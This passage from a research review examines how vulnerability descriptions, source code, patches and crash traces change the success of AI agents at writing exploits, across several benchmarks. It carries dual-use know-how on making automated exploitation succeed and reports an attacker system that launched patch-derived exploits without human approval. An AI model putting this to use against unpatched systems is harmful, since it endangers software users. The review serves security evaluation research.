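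Recall from training may also play a part. Every test CVE has a published exploit, and some of the CVEs are famous, such as the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. If the models were mostly remembering those exploits, the CVE number would be an obvious cue, but the marked improvement came one level later. This is some evidence against recall as the main explanation, although the product's name in the CVE text could already have been a sufficient cue.

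Advisories may still be useful despite the levelling off. Level 4 has the advisory instead of the NVD data, so similar scores at levels 3 and 4 would mean that either source is good enough. Level 5 adds a second account of the same flaw, much of which repeats the first. If Chen and colleagues had added the advisory first, the gain attributed to the NVD data might have been attributed to the advisory. The material at level 6 could in principle be decisive, since a code change can show exactly where the flaw is. But these models had no running target to test ideas on, and an agent with one might make better use of the material.

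### How far to trust the judge

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, assigned the scores without running any of the exploits. Under its scoring rules, an answer with no exploit can earn points on only one criterion, which covers how the program confirms its own success and is worth up to four points. GPT-5 averaged 4.10 of the 26 points on the flaws that allow code execution, and 2.24 of those points came from that criterion, which suggests that many of its answers contained no exploit.

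GPT-5.2 was also one of the 17 models tested, and it came second on those flaws. If the judge favoured its own style, that would distort the ranking of models. It would distort the measured effect of context less, because the same judge scored all six levels.

A more serious problem for comparing the levels is that the scoring rules reward details found in the extra material. An exploit earns up to half a point for targeting the right version and up to 1.5 points for using the right address, parameters and form of request. A model that copies the affected versions from the NVD data into its program can score higher even if the program fails for another reason. These amounts are small and probably don't account for the whole rise, but they tend to add to it.

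Given both the NVD data and the advisory, the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged only 2.99 out of five points for targeting the right flaw in the right way. The older GPT-4o averaged 0.97. Chen and colleagues recommend running exploits as the main test of correctness and using AI judges for secondary qualities. Zhao and colleagues found a success rate of 8% for web flaws when models had only a description, so it isn't safe to assume that many of the drafts would work.

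### Descriptions for agents that already have the patched program

Wijayadi and colleagues tested descriptions under very different conditions, since their agents already had both the old and the patched program. The researchers ran two agents on the same 50 tasks with and without a description:

| Agent | Description | Triggered the flaw | Completed an exploit | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
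| Codex | No | 45 (90%) | 12 (24%) | 2.5 hours | $32.93 |
| Codex | Yes | 43 (86%) | 10 (20%) | 2.2 hours | $34.33 |
| Kimi | No | 32 (64%) | 0 | 5.0 hours | $30.90 |
| Kimi | Yes | 35 (70%) | 1 (2%) | 4.9 hours | $32.49 |

Codex did slightly worse with the description and Kimi did slightly better. None of the four changes is statistically significant. The largest, Kimi's three extra triggers, would have a p-value of 0.25 even if no task moved in the opposite direction.

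A change of two or three tasks means little, judging by the repeated runs that Wijayadi and colleagues made on a separate comparison of 20 tasks. Codex triggered the flaw in 68.3% of single attempts and in at least one of two attempts 83.3% of the time, which implies that two attempts at the same task with the same material had different outcomes on 30% of the tasks. If the 50 tasks in the description experiment were equally unpredictable, about 15 of them would change outcome between one run and the next by chance. If each of those 15 were equally likely to change in either direction, the total would shift by at least three about 61% of the time, which is more than the change of two in Codex's total.

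These numbers make an effect like the one in the 2024 experiment very unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest benefit or show that descriptions harm Codex. Codex already scored 90% at triggering flaws without a description, so it had little room to improve. It had plenty of room on exploits, but a description seldom explains how to turn a crash into control of a program.

Individual runs show effects of the description that the averages don't. On one task, Kimi followed the description to an outdated decompression routine and completed an exploit in 2.6 hours for $9.39. Without the description, it pursued other ideas about the decoder for 10.7 hours, spent $56.30, and didn't produce a valid crash. On another task, Codex used the description to go directly to a fault in how a graphics program handles image layers. Without it, Codex explored unrelated image formats before reaching the same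 general problem, and it failed the test because its final input also crashed the patched version.

Wijayadi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how a description can help, but the totals imply that descriptions hurt on other tasks. In the graphics task, the description led Codex to the flaw, but Codex still didn't complete an exploit there. This suggests one possible reason for the worse results. The benchmark also counts exploits that use a different flaw from the one the patch repaired, so an agent that concentrates on the described flaw may miss a more useful one nearby. AutoGPT's results in CVE-Bench fit the same pattern.

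### When a description helps

One explanation for most of these results is that a description helps when the main obstacle is finding the flaw and the agent has nothing else that would reveal it. The description helped GPT-4 enormously in 2024, when it had a running website but no patch and could not keep working long enough to try many kinds of attack. Codex could work for hours and compare the patched program with the old one, and adding a description made no measurable difference.

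The explanation also predicts that when both agents have the patch, a weaker agent should gain more from a description than a stronger one, because the weaker agent learns less from the patch. Kimi did gain and Codex did not, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence. The explanation also has to allow for agents that are too weak to benefit from a description. The nine models that scored zero in the 2024 experiment had the same descriptions as GPT-4, but they couldn't do several of the steps that come after finding the flaw.

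AutoGPT is harder to explain because it did better without the description, even though it had no patch and finding a flaw was a real obstacle. The explanation holds only if the described flaw is also the best one available to the agent. That condition will often fail for badly maintained software with several flaws, where an attacker doesn't care which one works.

The studies differ in too many other ways to treat their success rates as points on one scale:

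| Study | Targets | What else the system had | Test of success | Rate without and with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 flaws, mostly in web applications | Running target, web search | Human check, any of five attempts | 7% and 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40 critical flaws in web applications | Running target, list of goals | Automatic check, any of five attempts | Up to 13% and up to 25% |
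| Chen and colleagues | 68 flaws with published exploits | No target, one prompt | AI judge, nothing run | Not measured, as every level had the description |
| Wijayadi and colleagues (Codex) | 50 memory flaws in compiled programs | Running target, old and patched programs, no web search | Secret retrieved from the target | 24% and 20% |

How much a description helps depends on the type of target. An outsider sees only a web application's pages, but some of its flaws depend on code that runs on the server. One of the 15 flaws in the 2024 experiment came from the way a shop's software handled simultaneous orders. It is hard to tell from outside whether a site has this flaw, so a description is almost the only way to learn of it. Someone with a compiled program has all the code, even if it is hard to read, and can test guesses against it until the budget runs out.

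A better test would use one agent and one set of tasks under four conditions: the old program alone, with a description, with the patched version, and with both. Wijayadi and colleagues ran three of these, though not all on the same tasks, but did not test the old program with only a description. If the explanation is right, the description should help Codex far more in that condition than it did when Codex could already see what the patch had changed.

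## Source code and how much of it to give

An attacker may learn from a description which page or function is faulty. Source code also shows what happens to a request before it reaches that point, but there is usually far too much to read in full. In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues gave two models increasing amounts of public material on 100 flaws in web applications. They then selected the relevant code by hand to see how much the models would improve.

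### One hundred flaws at three stages of disclosure

The flaws date from 2017 to 2024 and belong to five common types. The researchers drew them at random from the US National Vulnerability Database and kept those in open-source applications that they could exploit themselves. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, each worked from a single prompt and couldn't run anything. The researchers tested every proof of concept by hand on a local copy of the application. They ran each prompt three times and counted a flaw as solved only if all three results worked.

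| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |

Eight descriptions were enough without any code. Three explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five made the cause clear, for example by naming the faulty component and the input field, and involved applications with no further protection.

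With the full files, GPT-4o succeeded on eight more flaws and DeepSeek-R1 on 14 more. These gains show only how much the code around a known patch helps, because the models never received the files without the patch and the researchers used the patch to decide which files to include.

### What the failed attempts were missing

Even with all three kinds of material, GPT-4o failed on 79 flaws and DeepSeek-R1 failed on 66. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues divided the job into small steps, such as finding where outside input enters the program and working out which address to send it to. They asked GPT-4o to write down its answer to each step and read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had already written.

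They distinguished two kinds of code that a model might need. "Vulnerability context" shows the flaw: where the attacker's input enters, what the program does to it, and where it causes harm. "Navigation context" shows how to reach the flaw. In the badge program, the line that copies the name is vulnerability context, and the checks on the badge type and the date are navigation context.

A patch seldom changes both the flawed code and the code that loads it. In one simplified example from the paper, the flawed file won't run if a visitor opens it directly. A second file loads it, but only when the request includes a particular setting. A programmer can fix the flaw without changing the second file, so a model that receives only the changed files cannot learn about the setting.

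| Code missing from the prompt | GPT-4o (79 failures) | DeepSeek-R1 (66 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that shows the flaw | 60.8% | 66.7% |
| Code that shows how a request reaches it | 81.0% | 86.4% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many prompts lacked both. Zhao and colleagues write that 86.4% of failures "stem from" missing navigation context, but counting failures can't establish that, because some successful prompts may have lacked it too, and a model that lacked it may also have failed for another reason. Missing code wasn't the only problem either. In nearly 38% of GPT-4o's failures on cross-site scripting, the prompt contained all the code it needed. Across all five types, when the code was complete, GPT-4o missed some of the relevant parts about a quarter of the time. When it found them all, it failed to work out the right input or route about a third of the time.

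### Whole files or selected functions

Zhao and colleagues then added the missing code, which is a better test of whether it mattered. Starting from the description and the patch, they traced the attacker's input through the program to the place where it did harm. Then they worked backwards from the flawed code until they reached a page that any visitor could open. They prepared one version with every file on this route in full and another with only the functions involved (a function is a named block of code that does one job). When a model had failed even with complete files, they cut those files down to the relevant functions.

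With the selected functions, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 38% and DeepSeek-R1's from 34% to 54%. Success rates with whole files were 9 to 13 percentage points lower than with functions, so whole files can have raised the starting rates by only 4 to 11 points.

The added code may not explain the whole rise. The new prompts also gave the address of the page where the attack starts, so the model had less navigation to work out. In addition, the researchers describe this stage as a second try at the flaws where the first attempt had failed. If the earlier successes carried over, chance could raise the total but not lower it. Rerunning the failed prompts unchanged would have shown how much the second try contributed.

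Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of functions over whole files to irrelevant code, which draws the model's limited attention away from the flaw. This is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because some of the "whole files" were incomplete. Some whole-file prompts exceeded the models' limits of 64,000 tokens (DeepSeek-R1) or 128,000 (GPT-4o), a token being a word or a piece of one, so the researchers removed functions they judged irrelevant to the flaw. Because the limits differed, the two models may have seen different versions of the same file. Removing irrelevant code probably made whole files look better than they would have in full, but removing something useful by mistake would have had the opposite effect.

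Another possible explanation is that a prompt with only six functions shows the model which code matters, while a model given whole files has to work that out. Testing a third prompt, with the whole files and the six functions marked, could separate the two explanations. If models did as well with this prompt as with the functions alone, their difficulty would be finding the right code, and a tester could fix that by marking the relevant functions. If they did worse, the problem would be the amount of text, and the tester would have to cut the code.

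### Why some types of flaw gained more

The benefit of selected functions varied widely by type. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of flaws.

| Type | What goes wrong | Flaws | GPT-4o, before and after | DeepSeek-R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | A logged-in user's browser sends a request the user never intended | 17 | 3 → 10 | 5 → 10 |
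| SQL injection | Input changes the meaning of a database query | 26 | 6 → 10 | 9 → 16 |
| Unrestricted file upload | The site accepts a dangerous file | 12 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | A page delivers the attacker's script to other people's browsers | 31 | 7 → 10 | 12 → 16 |
| Command injection | Input becomes part of a system command | 14 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 6 |

To forge a request, an attacker mainly needs its address and fields, and the navigation code contains both. That code was missing in up to 92.8% of GPT-4o's failures on this type, so adding it had the most potential to help here.

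In command injection, the program often changes the input several times before using it. In cross-site scripting, the input has to fit the exact syntax of the page around it. The code shows these requirements, but the model still has to find an input that satisfies all of them, and both models did this poorly. They did much better on these two vulnerability types when Zhao and colleagues added guided reasoning and feedback, which fits the idea that missing code was no longer the main obstacle.

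Part of the gain for SQL injection may come from an easier test, because the researchers accepted a database error as proof of the flaw. An attacker who wants to read the database needs more than an error. The numbers are also small. The "limited" benefit for command injection is one extra flaw per model, and two more would have made it look substantial.

### Who selects the code

The study tested old models, and all its applications were written in PHP, a language for web servers. A modern agent also wouldn't be limited to one prompt and could open the missing file or try another address. The models might have memorised the flaws, which were all public. The researchers checked for this by prompting with only a CVE number, and the results didn't match the real flaws. This is some evidence against memorisation, although familiar code could still lead a model to recall a flaw.

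The most serious limitation is that experts selected the code after carrying out each attack themselves. A real attacker or tester would have to do much of the work of finding and reaching the flaw before they could give the model such a prompt. The model fees for the whole study came to about $40, but the researchers spent more than 600 hours building the test sites and more than 121 hours checking the results.

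*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much worse agents do when they have to find such information themselves. It tested five agents on 50 web flaws. When given accurate information about each flaw, the agents exploited up to 90% of them, but on their own they found only about 50% of the intended flaws. An agent that matched the best figure on both tasks would exploit about 45% of the flaws unaided, if the ones it found were no easier to exploit than the rest. The supplied information covered more than source code, so these figures can't be applied directly to Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

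Agents can also select the code themselves. In *AXE*, one agent plans the attack and another searches the source to answer the planner's questions. The second agent lists folders, reads files and replies with short summaries and a few lines of code, much like the function-level extracts that Zhao and colleagues prepared by hand. On the 40 web flaws of CVE-Bench, the system exploited 12 (30%) when it had the source, the type of weakness and its location, and four (10%) when it had none of these. All four were among the 12, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.008. The experiment removed all three kinds of information at once, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the source.

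A single agent given the same material exploited only seven. All the systems in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, so how an agent is organised to read and use code can matter, in addition to its access to the code.

AXE's failures suggest that agents still struggle to find the right entry point even when they can look it up. Ten of the 25 failures that the researchers analysed involved the wrong entry point. Zhao and colleagues' models often lacked the code that showed the route, but AXE's agents usually had it and still chose wrongly. The planner made the first error in 19 of the 25 cases, and the search agent in only two. The search agent could generally find what the planner requested, so the planner's queries and conclusions were the greater weakness.

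Ordinary software can also do some of the selection. Program analysis tools trace how data moves through code, which Zhao and colleagues did by hand. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes PAGENT, an agent that uses such analysis. It ran on DeepSeek 3.1, which had been among the weakest models on CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source projects. PAGENT outperformed any combination of the benchmark's three leading agents. This shows that cheap models can do well in such a system, but it doesn't show how much the analysis contributed, because PAGENT also differs from those agents in other ways.

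*PoC-Gym* (2026) found a smaller benefit on 20 flaws in Java programs. Supplying automatically computed data paths helped reduce false positives, which were exploits that seemed to work but never reached the real flaw. Some of these simulated the flaw in their own code.

### The same targets with and without source

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, isolated the effect of source access better than most studies. They wrote 20 small programs with one flaw each, ten web services in Python and ten network services in C. Agents could contact the running program in every test, and in half the tests they could also read its source. The prompts were the same except that the researchers replaced references to code when there was none to read. An agent succeeded if it named the right type of flaw and an automatic check confirmed that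 its attack had an effect.

Across 600 runs with three models, the success rate was 67.0% with source and 32.7% without it. Averaged by target, the rate rose with source from about 61% to 88% for the web services and from about 5% to 46% for the C services. It was higher with source for 14 of the 20 targets and lower for none. Two of the other six were so easy that every run succeeded with or without source.

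The remaining four were C programs that no agent exploited, with or without the source code. The source did help agents identify the flaws. Agents that had it named the correct type of flaw in more than half the runs on each program, and in every run on two of them, while agents without it never did.

David and Gervais also report confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true rates plausibly lie. They write that the intervals with and without source don't overlap for four of their five ways of organising agents, but their table shows this for only two. Their conclusion that source helps still holds, because both conditions used the same targets, which the intervals don't account for, and every target whose result changed did better with source.

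The programs were only 15 to 44 lines long, however, so the experiment shows how much source code helps when an agent can read all of it at once. A single agent succeeded in 68.3% of runs with source and 33.3% without, a gap of 35 points. The gap fell to about 22 points when three agents worked independently and the best result counted, so repeated attempts partly made up for not having the source.

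Source code made a much smaller difference in a test on full-sized software. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested five agents on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in 13 Android apps, working either from a malicious app on the victim's phone or from an ordinary account on the app's server. Hidden checks detected whether an attack had done something that should be impossible, such as changing another user's data. Each agent had two runs of two hours for each combination of app, type of attack and level of access. At least one run succeeded in 28.8% of combinations when the agents had only the compiled app, and in 32.8% when they also had the source.

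With source code, successes rose from 36 to 41 out of 125, a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. Refusals may have hidden part of the effect. Claude Code refused in 25.0% of its runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5, and it did not succeed more often with source code using either model. The other three agents had no recorded refusals, and their combined success rate rose from 28.0% to 34.7%.

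The two experiments probably got different results largely because their agents had different access to the program when they lacked source code. David and Gervais's agents could see only the program's replies over a network connection. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs the whole app in compiled form. Its makers had scrambled the code to make it hard to read, but a capable agent could still study it. All 13 apps are also open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. Access to the compiled app and any such exposure would both reduce the measured benefit of source. Zhang and colleagues also used newer models and far larger apps, so no single cause can be proved.

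Source code increased the variety of flaws that agents found more than it increased their success rate. Zhang and colleagues' agents found 17 distinct vulnerabilities with source and 12 without, including seven found only with source and two found only without. Many of the additional flaws were in apps that agents could already exploit, so finding them would help an attacker who needs one way in only a little, but would be more useful to a defender who wants to fix every flaw. Wang and colleagues also saw some agents search the source for a different flaw after deciding that they couldn't exploit the one they had been given.

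Source code also doesn't replace a running target. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, tested Claude Mythos Preview on web applications with known flaws. The model did best with both the source and the live site, and losing the live site hurt its performance more than losing the source, even though the test favoured source by using only flaws visible in the code alone. But Ziegler works for XBOW, which sells automated attacks on live sites as a security service, and his article gives few absolute success rates from this private benchmark. The result still makes sense, because an agent can read the code to find a promising flaw and a possible way to exploit it, but needs the running site to learn how the owner configured it and whether the last attempt worked.

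## Patches and updated programs

A patch narrows an attacker's search to the code that changed. In the badge program, the one new line also shows which field of the file to change and how long to make it. Brumley and colleagues automated this kind of reasoning in 2008, and language models can now do some of it by reading the code.

The patched program also lets an attacker run the same input on the old and new versions and see which ones crash. An input that crashes only the old version has probably triggered the flaw that the patch repaired. If the new version crashes too, either the crash has another cause or the patch is incomplete. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents trying to reproduce known flaws sometimes crashed the patched programs, and those crashes led the researchers to 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

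Attackers already use AI to write exploits from patches. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered a system built to do this. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system compared popular website software before and after each security fix, wrote an attack, and launched it at sites that hadn't updated, without waiting for human approval. Google explains that an AI looking for an unknown flaw has to search widely, while one that starts from a fix mainly has to read the two versions and the software maker's notes. The discovery shows that attackers consider patches worth reading, but measuring how much the patches help requires controlled experiments.

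### The code change and the programmer's message

Open-source projects usually publish a repair as a commit, which contains the changed lines and a message explaining them. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the message helps an AI agent that already has the changed lines. They gave the agent the commits that repaired 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, along with the kernel's source and a running copy of the vulnerable version. The agent had no internet access and up to 10 hours per flaw. It succeeded if it crashed the kernel, so the experiment doesn't measure whether it could take control of the kernel.

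With the full commit, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the flaws, at an average of 12 minutes and $2.49 per success. Its success rate was 59% for flaws repaired before its training data ended and 52% for later ones, a difference well within chance, so memory probably explains little of the result. The researchers then removed the messages and kept the code changes:

| Model | Reproduced with message | Reproduced without | Only with message | Only without message |
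|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 | 39 | 23 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 47 | 36 | 18 | 7 |

McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. Some of these flaws would have changed outcome anyway. When Pu and colleagues repeated the first model's run with the messages, 18 flaws changed outcome, but the changes nearly balanced, with 11 losses and seven gains. Removing the messages changed the outcome for 29 flaws, 23 of them losses.

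The messages seem to help in the same way as a vulnerability description. Thirteen of them didn't mention any problem that an outsider could trigger, and removing those made no overall difference to the stronger model. Another 79 mentioned such a problem without explaining how to trigger it, and when those were removed, the model succeeded on a net 15 fewer flaws. Only eight messages gave the steps, so most of the benefit came from messages that described the problem but not how to trigger it.

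The agent seldom failed because it couldn't reach the relevant code. In 29 of its failed runs, the stronger model set a point in the code where the kernel should pause, and the kernel reached it every time. Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that no version of the agent had reproduced, and attributed eight of these failures to a wrong or incomplete understanding of the flaw. A patch shows what the programmer changed, but the damage may occur elsewhere. In one case, the patch and its message both mentioned one kind of object in memory, so the agents tried to corrupt that object. The flaw actually damaged a related object that neither mentioned.

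Pu and colleagues always supplied the code change, so their experiment can't show how much it contributes. Zhao and colleagues tested web vulnerabilities with and without the code change, and both of their models did better with it.

### Reading a compiled update

Many updates reach users only in compiled form, with no commit message and little of what makes source code readable. An analyst then needs a tool that matches functions between the old and new programs and lists those that differ. The list can be long, because an update may combine several fixes with new features, and rebuilding a program can change the compiled code of functions that nobody edited.

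David and Gervais (2026), in *Patch2Vuln*, tested whether an AI system could find the security repair in such a list. For each of 20 security updates to Ubuntu, a version of Linux, they used ordinary software to compare the old and new programs, rank the changed functions by how security-related they looked, and prepare extracts for GPT-5.5. They gave the model no advisory, source code or web page. The comparison software reported 1,410 changed functions in total, or about 70 per update.

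The model identified a repaired function in 10 of the 20 updates. In six of the ten failures, the comparison and ranking software left the right function out of the candidates, and in a seventh the function's code was missing from the extracts. Excluding these seven updates, where the model lacked the code it needed, it succeeded on 10 of 13. One of the six updates without the right candidate involved two versions of a network tool that were far apart in age, with 496 changed functions between them. David and Gervais recommend comparing the versions immediately before and after a repair to reduce the number of unrelated changes.

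They also included five updates with no security repair, to see whether the model would invent one. Two of the updates left the program unchanged, and the other three changed between 20 and 727 functions. The model reported no vulnerability in any of them.

The system could identify a flaw in a compiled update without being able to trigger it. In Expat, a library that reads XML files, the model found the right function and correctly described the flaw as an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. But the old and new versions behaved the same on all 41 test inputs, and no run on any update caused a crash. Fixes for integer overflows often guard against sizes that small test files can't reach. The system could also run only a limited set of prepared tests, so a more flexible agent might have done better.

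### One hundred compiled programs

CyberBinGym, a benchmark that Wijayadi and colleagues published in November 2026, has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects that handle images, documents, network traffic, compression and encryption. For each task, an agent received the old and patched programs in compiled form, with the names removed. It could run both programs, examine them in a debugger, and use a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate source code. It was not given source code, a description or an example of a triggering input.

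The researchers started with flaws that already had a triggering input and rebuilt both the old and new versions of each program. They kept 604 pairs in which the input still triggered the flaw in the old version but not in the new one, and selected the 100 tasks from these. The median difference between the two versions was 1,003 lines of source code, spread over about 30 files, so an agent often had to find the repair among unrelated changes. The median program had about 2,800 functions.

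The main tests ran under trusted-access programmes with the models' safeguards disabled. The results therefore show what the models can do, but the models might refuse an ordinary customer's requests.

| Agent and model | Recovered the flaw | Completed an exploit | Average cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
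| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

"Recovered" means that the agent passed the differential crash test. These rates are much higher than the 10 out of 20 in the Ubuntu experiment, but the tasks differed. Every flaw in CyberBinGym had a known trigger, while the Ubuntu updates included repairs that are hard to test. CyberBinGym's agents could also go back to the program for more evidence when their first comparison found nothing useful.

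The recovery rates may be somewhat too high. According to the paper's main text, a crash must be of the expected kind, but according to an appendix, the test checks how the program exits, not which flaw caused the crash. Many updates changed a lot of code, so an input could crash only the old version because the update also fixed a different flaw. On one task, Kimi focused on a fault that only made the program stop itself at an internal check, while Codex found and exploited the intended flaw.

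The type of flaw affected how often Codex exploited it more than how often Codex recovered it from a patch. Codex recovered 37 of the 40 flaws in which a program reads or writes outside the intended area of memory, but completed exploits for only four of the 40. It recovered 13 of the 15 flaws in which a program follows an invalid memory address, and exploited eight of the 15.

Some tasks may have been impossible to exploit, but this doesn't explain most of the difference between agents. Twenty-two tasks were each exploited by at least one agent. Of these, Codex got no further than a crash on two, Claude on 13 and Kimi on 17, although all three had the same pair of programs.

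### With and without the patched program

To measure what the patched program contributed, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 tasks with both versions and again with only the old one:

| | Old program only | Old and patched programs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the flaw | 11 (55%) | 18 (90%) |
| Completed an exploit | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) |
| Average cost per task | $36.59 | $31.42 |
| Average time | 2.7 hours | 2.4 hours |

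Codex succeeded more often with the patched program, and the cost per recovered flaw, including failed attempts, fell from $67 to about $35.

One pair of runs shows how an updated program can lead to savings. The old version of a networking program kept using a memory address after it was out of date, and the new version recalculated the address. Given both versions, Codex noticed the change and exploited the flaw. With only the old version, it explored the program's message format in general and never reached the faulty code.

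The evidence is stronger for the recovery gain than for the exploit gain. With the patched program, Codex recovered all but two flaws, so at most two tasks can have got worse. McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.065 for recovery, depending on how many got worse. The exploit gain was a net three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

Each condition had only one run per task. In Wijayadi and colleagues' repeated runs, Codex attempted each of 20 tasks three times. It recovered the flaw in 41 of the 60 runs and completed an exploit in seven. The published rates imply that it exploited three tasks once, two tasks twice, and none all three times.

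The paper doesn't say whether these were the same 20 tasks. If they were, and Codex had the patched program each time, it recovered 13.7 flaws and exploited 2.3 in an average run, but recovered 18 and exploited five in the run used for the comparison. Using the averages would reduce the gains over the old program alone from seven recoveries to 2.7 and from three exploits to 0.3. Variation between runs would then account for more than half of the recovery gain and nearly all of the exploit gain.

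The tasks may have been the same, because the totals match. Over the three runs, Codex recovered 18 flaws and exploited five tasks at least once, and its totals in the comparison were identical. That would happen if the run in the comparison was one of the three and the other two solved nothing new. Those two runs would then have averaged 11.5 recoveries and one exploit, about the same as Codex managed without the patched program. But the match may be a coincidence, and the single run without the patched program could itself have been lucky or unlucky. Running both conditions three times would cost about $4,100 at these prices and give a much better estimate.

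A patched program also does little to help an agent that can't interpret it. With GPT-5.6's extended reasoning switched off, Codex recovered only six of the 20 flaws when given both the old and patched programs, and exploited none. With full reasoning, it recovered 11 from the old program alone.

### How the successful runs used the patch

Wijayadi and colleagues also examined the records of the 26 successful exploits in the main evaluation, 20 by Codex and six by Claude, to see whether the patch had influenced them.

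| Influence of the patch | Codex | Claude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: it pointed to the flaw that the agent exploited | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Indirect: it affected where the agent searched | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Unclear from the record | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In one case, Codex identified a length check that had been added to the new version of a font-handling function, then exploited the lack of that check in the old version.

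The indirect cases are weaker evidence that the patch helped. In three of them, the comparison led Codex to a part of the program where it later found a flaw it could exploit. In the other four, Codex studied the repaired bug, decided it was too weak to give control, and searched elsewhere. In one of these four, involving the document program Ghostscript, the repaired bug could leak information but not overwrite anything useful, so Codex moved on to a different component. An agent without the patch might have reached that component sooner, since it would have had no reason to examine the weaker bug first.

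The auditor was Codex with GPT-5.6, which had also produced 20 of the 26 exploits. It had to cite messages and test results for each label, which makes the labels easier to check. But the records contain what an agent wrote about its decisions, which may not fully reflect why it made them.

An audit can show how an agent used the patch, whereas the 20-task comparison gives only totals. In the comparison, a run counts as a success with the patch even if the patch played no part. This may have happened in one of Claude's unclear cases, where Claude developed its exploit before it established what the patch had changed. But an audit can't show whether the agent would have succeeded without the patch, so direct influence in 17 of 26 successes doesn't mean that 17 exploits depended on it. This audit also covered only successes, so it missed any runs in which the patch misled the agent and the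 agent never recovered. The comparison includes those failures in its totals.

### Programs with standard defences

Distributors often compile programs with extra defences against memory attacks. To test how much these help, Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs for the 20 tasks that Codex had exploited in the main evaluation. The new builds included a hidden value that reveals when an overflow has overwritten nearby memory, random placement of the program's code, and write protection for some of the tables that direct the program.

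Codex still found the flaw in 15 of the hardened programs, compared with 18 before hardening, but it completed only two exploits. On one task where it had previously taken control through an overflow, the program now detected the damage and stopped. The two exploits that still worked corrupted data that the added defences didn't protect.

The fall from 20 exploits to two overstates the effect of the defences. Wijayadi and colleagues caution that it also reflects variation in how Codex searched and failures to deliver inputs to the target. The variation in searching matters more because every task was one that Codex had already exploited, sometimes perhaps by luck. In the three-run experiment, when one run had exploited a task, another run on the same task succeeded only about 29% of the time. At that rate, Codex would have exploited only about six of the 20 programs on a second attempt, even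 without new defences. This rough estimate rests on just five tasks, but it suggests comparing the two successes against hardened programs with a baseline closer to six than to 20.

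## Location hints and crash evidence

A location hint identifies the faulty file, function or mechanism directly, whereas with a patch the reader has to work out why the code changed. For the badge program, a hint might identify the line that copies names, but not the rules about badge types and dates.

A crash report also shows how the program reached the failure, usually through a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time, often with file names and line numbers. The list runs from the point of failure back to the start of the program, but it doesn't show what the input contained. How close the report comes to locating the mistake depends on how the program was compiled. An ordinary build of the badge program fails only when it tries to follow the overwritten note, some time after the copying. A build with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses as the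 program runs, stops at the twenty-first letter, so its report points to the line that does the copying.

An input that triggers the flaw completes the first three of the attacker's four steps. An agent given such an input can easily produce its own crash report, so supplying the report as well adds little.

### Information as a difficulty setting

A benchmark can't distinguish between agents if they all score close to zero or close to 100%. Writing new tasks is slow, but researchers can make an existing task easier or harder by changing what they tell the agent. *CyberGym* does this with 1,507 memory flaws in 188 open-source projects. Each of its four levels includes everything in the level before:

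| Level | What the agent receives | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | A description of the flaw | Reading a public report that has no proof of concept |
| 2 | The stack trace from a known triggering input | Reading a report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | The patch and the repaired source code | Attacking users who haven't updated |

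In 2025, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 at all four levels using OpenHands, an open-source agent program. It reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. The success rate was much higher still with the stack trace and the patch. The agent never received the patch without the trace, so the experiment can't show how much the patch would help on its own.

The level 1 description already works as a location hint. The researchers wrote the descriptions from programmers' notes on the fixes, and they dropped flaws whose notes didn't give a rough location and cause. In one successful run, the description named the faulty function and the condition that triggers the flaw, and the agent found the function by searching for its name. The projects have a median of 387,491 lines of code, so searching by name saved a lot of reading.

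Part of the gain from level 0 to level 1 comes from knowing which flaw counts. A level 0 agent may look for any flaw, but if the one it finds is still in the repaired version, the agent fails the differential crash test and scores nothing.

The gain was also smaller for the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The agent reproduced five of them (3.5%) at level 0 and eight (5.6%) at level 1, compared with about 3.5% and 9.7% of the older flaws. Descriptions may have helped the model recall flaws it had read about, but a difference of three flaws is too small to tell. The difference between old and new flaws at level 1 could also be due to chance.

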